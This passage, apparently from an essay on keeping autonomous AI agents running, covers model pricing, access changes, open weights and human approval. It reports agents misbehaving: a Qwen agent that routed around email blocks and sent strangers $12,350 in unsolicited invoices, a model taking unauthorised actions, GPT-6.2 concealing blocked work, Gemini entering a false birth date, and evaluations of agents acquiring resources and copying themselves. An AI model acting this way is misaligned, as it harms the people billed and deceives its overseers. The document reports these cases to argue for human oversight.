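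When an agent runs on a rented model, the supplier can change the price, the terms or the product. Prices have moved both ways. OpenAI's November price cut would have reduced the daily bill in the example from about $553 with GPT-6 Astra to $262 with GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly because cached input became 60% cheaper. In July, OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in a single day (Willison, 2026). But when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it charged twice as much as for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* puts the gain in performance at 5.7%. An agent that always switched to the newest model would have doubled its costs for that gain.

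Fable 5's first weeks also show how quickly access can change. A US export-control directive took the model out of public use in June 2026, and it was still unavailable on 26 June, according to Buntz's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026). After it returned, Anthropic removed it from flat-rate subscriptions on 7 July and charged by the token. Financial Express' *Claude Fable 5’s access to be limited from today* (2026) attributes the change to a shortage of computing capacity. An agent that relied on Fable 5 and had a fixed monthly budget could have stopped twice within weeks, even if it had made no mistakes.

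A model's retirement is more predictable, since providers usually announce it. Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models* reports that OpenAI would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex on 14 October. Outages are even easier to survive. A service available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and a supervising program can retry until it returns.

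A suspended account is harder to deal with, because waiting may not help and the agent's own behaviour may be the cause. In Bottleneck Labs' second experiment, an agent using Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its provider blocked further messages. It paid for another email service, which blocked it too. It then used the payment company Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. If the agent had continued, it might have lost its payment account, its only way to receive money.

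### A model and a machine of one's own

Open weights remove some of these risks. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can keep running the same version for as long as suitable hardware exists, and no provider can retire it or raise its price. Switching to an open model may also be quick. Tunguz says he moved his agents to one in a weekend, after his yearly spending on models passed $100,000. He replayed six months of past tasks through the new model while agents adjusted the setup overnight. He says it performed identically at 12% of the cost.

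Owning the hardware is a bigger step. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 TB even at four bits each. Suppose a server that can run it costs $400,000, lasts five years and draws 10 kilowatts. The purchase then costs $219 a day, and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $36. The total of $255 is nearly as much as the Astra agent's daily bill, so the server would pay off only if it ran several agents or used a much smaller model.

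| | Rented model | Open weights on own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Can end the run | Provider, payment failure, change of terms | Broken part, power cut, loss of premises |
| Improves over time | Yes, when the provider releases a new model | Only if someone publishes better weights |
| Still needs from others | An account, a legal person, regular payment | Electricity, internet access, spare parts, repairs, a legal person |

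An agent that owns its server still has to hire somebody to replace a failed power supply, and that person needs access to the building. The agent could keep copies of its records in several data centres so that no single failure was fatal, but each centre would require another contract. If it rents a server instead, the provider handles repairs, probably better than the agent could arrange.

### Is it still the same agent after a change of model?

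Whether an agent remains the same system after changing models depends on why one asks. A customer with a two-year warranty cares whether somebody honours it, and a shop that keeps its records, money, contracts and instructions is the same shop under a new manager. By that standard, Luna remained the same system when it moved from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. This seems the right standard for endless operation, since useful work continues and the model is one of several replaceable parts.

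A year without a fatal error is safety evidence only for the model that worked during that year, because its successor may behave differently. According to Hardwareluxx, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely in two tests to conceal that their work was blocked, for instance by a missing file. An owner who relied on the old model to report such problems would have to test the new one for this, even if it scored higher on everything else. The new model may also inherit drift from the old one's records.

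A harness could automate part of the move to a new model by replaying old tasks on it, as Tunguz did, and switching only if the results were at least as good. The agent would then depend on that model's developer only as a supplier.

### Obtaining resources and keeping copies

Evaluators test whether agents can obtain resources and maintain copies of themselves, because an agent that did both without permission would be hard to stop. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates on separate parts of this problem rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tests used controlled, simplified settings, and the institute cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

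Success rates on separate parts of a job also overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole job. If a job had five parts and an agent completed each with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it would complete all five 8% of the time. It would then have to keep paying for its computing while providers and banks looked for misuse. The business experiments of 2026 test whether newer models can keep paying by lawful means. Andon Labs says it built Pion partly to inform the public about how well AI systems can acquire resources by running companies. So far, these systems have mostly spent money that people gave them.

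Another obstacle is that many companies ask for identification before they open an account. Faisal reports that in the Andon Labs test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to do so because the statement would be false. Astra declined to accept websites' terms on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. The more scrupulous agents therefore depended more on people. An agent honest enough to trust with a business may need a person to sign for it until the law or the forms change.

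An authorised system needs much less than these evaluations measure. A backup that its owner has approved and paid for protects it from a hardware failure, so it does not need to spread to other machines.

### Permission and its price

People can limit an agent by capping its budget, restricting what it may do alone and keeping the power to stop it. Holloran does all three. His script checks how much of his usage allowance is left before each session. His agents work under a separate account that can propose changes but can't approve them, and they write questions about his priorities in a file instead of guessing. OpenAI paused access to its long-horizon model in 2026 after the model took unauthorised actions. Bottleneck Labs stopped two of its seven agents because strangers complained.

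A spending cap limits only an agent's spending. The Qwen agent had $300 but billed people for 41 times that amount. To contain such harm, an owner also needs to limit the agent's invoices, messages and promises. Critics of the GutCheck experiment made a similar point, since Saul could send email and change prices without a quota or anyone's approval.

The case for keeping people involved is that no agent has run long enough to show that its rate of fatal errors stays low over years, and a drifting agent may report that all is well. If permission expires unless a person renews it, an agent that nobody is watching eventually stops. Without such a limit, it stops only when its money runs out or someone notices the damage. Keeping people involved also means that somebody responsible can apologise, pay compensation or go to court.

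However, waiting for people wastes much of the time agents could spend working. If an agent needs approval after every hour of work and the answer takes two hours on average, it works only eight hours a day. Reviewers may also approve most requests. In one November session, Holloran's agents proposed 36 changes, and he merged 33 of them within a few hours. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may stop reading carefully, and then the delay adds little safety. For some useful jobs, such as monitoring a remote instrument or responding to a fault at night, nobody is available to give approval.

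The two positions conflict less over renewing permission than over approving single actions. SaaStr, a company that organises events for software businesses, had a person supervise its finance agent for three deals and let it handle the fourth alone. It reports one incorrect invoice since then. An owner can relax approval this way for frequent, easily reversed actions and keep it for actions such as signing a lease or emailing a thousand people. Renewing the whole arrangement might take ten minutes a month, or two hours a year. Most owners would therefore have hardly any reason to remove this last bit of human involvement.
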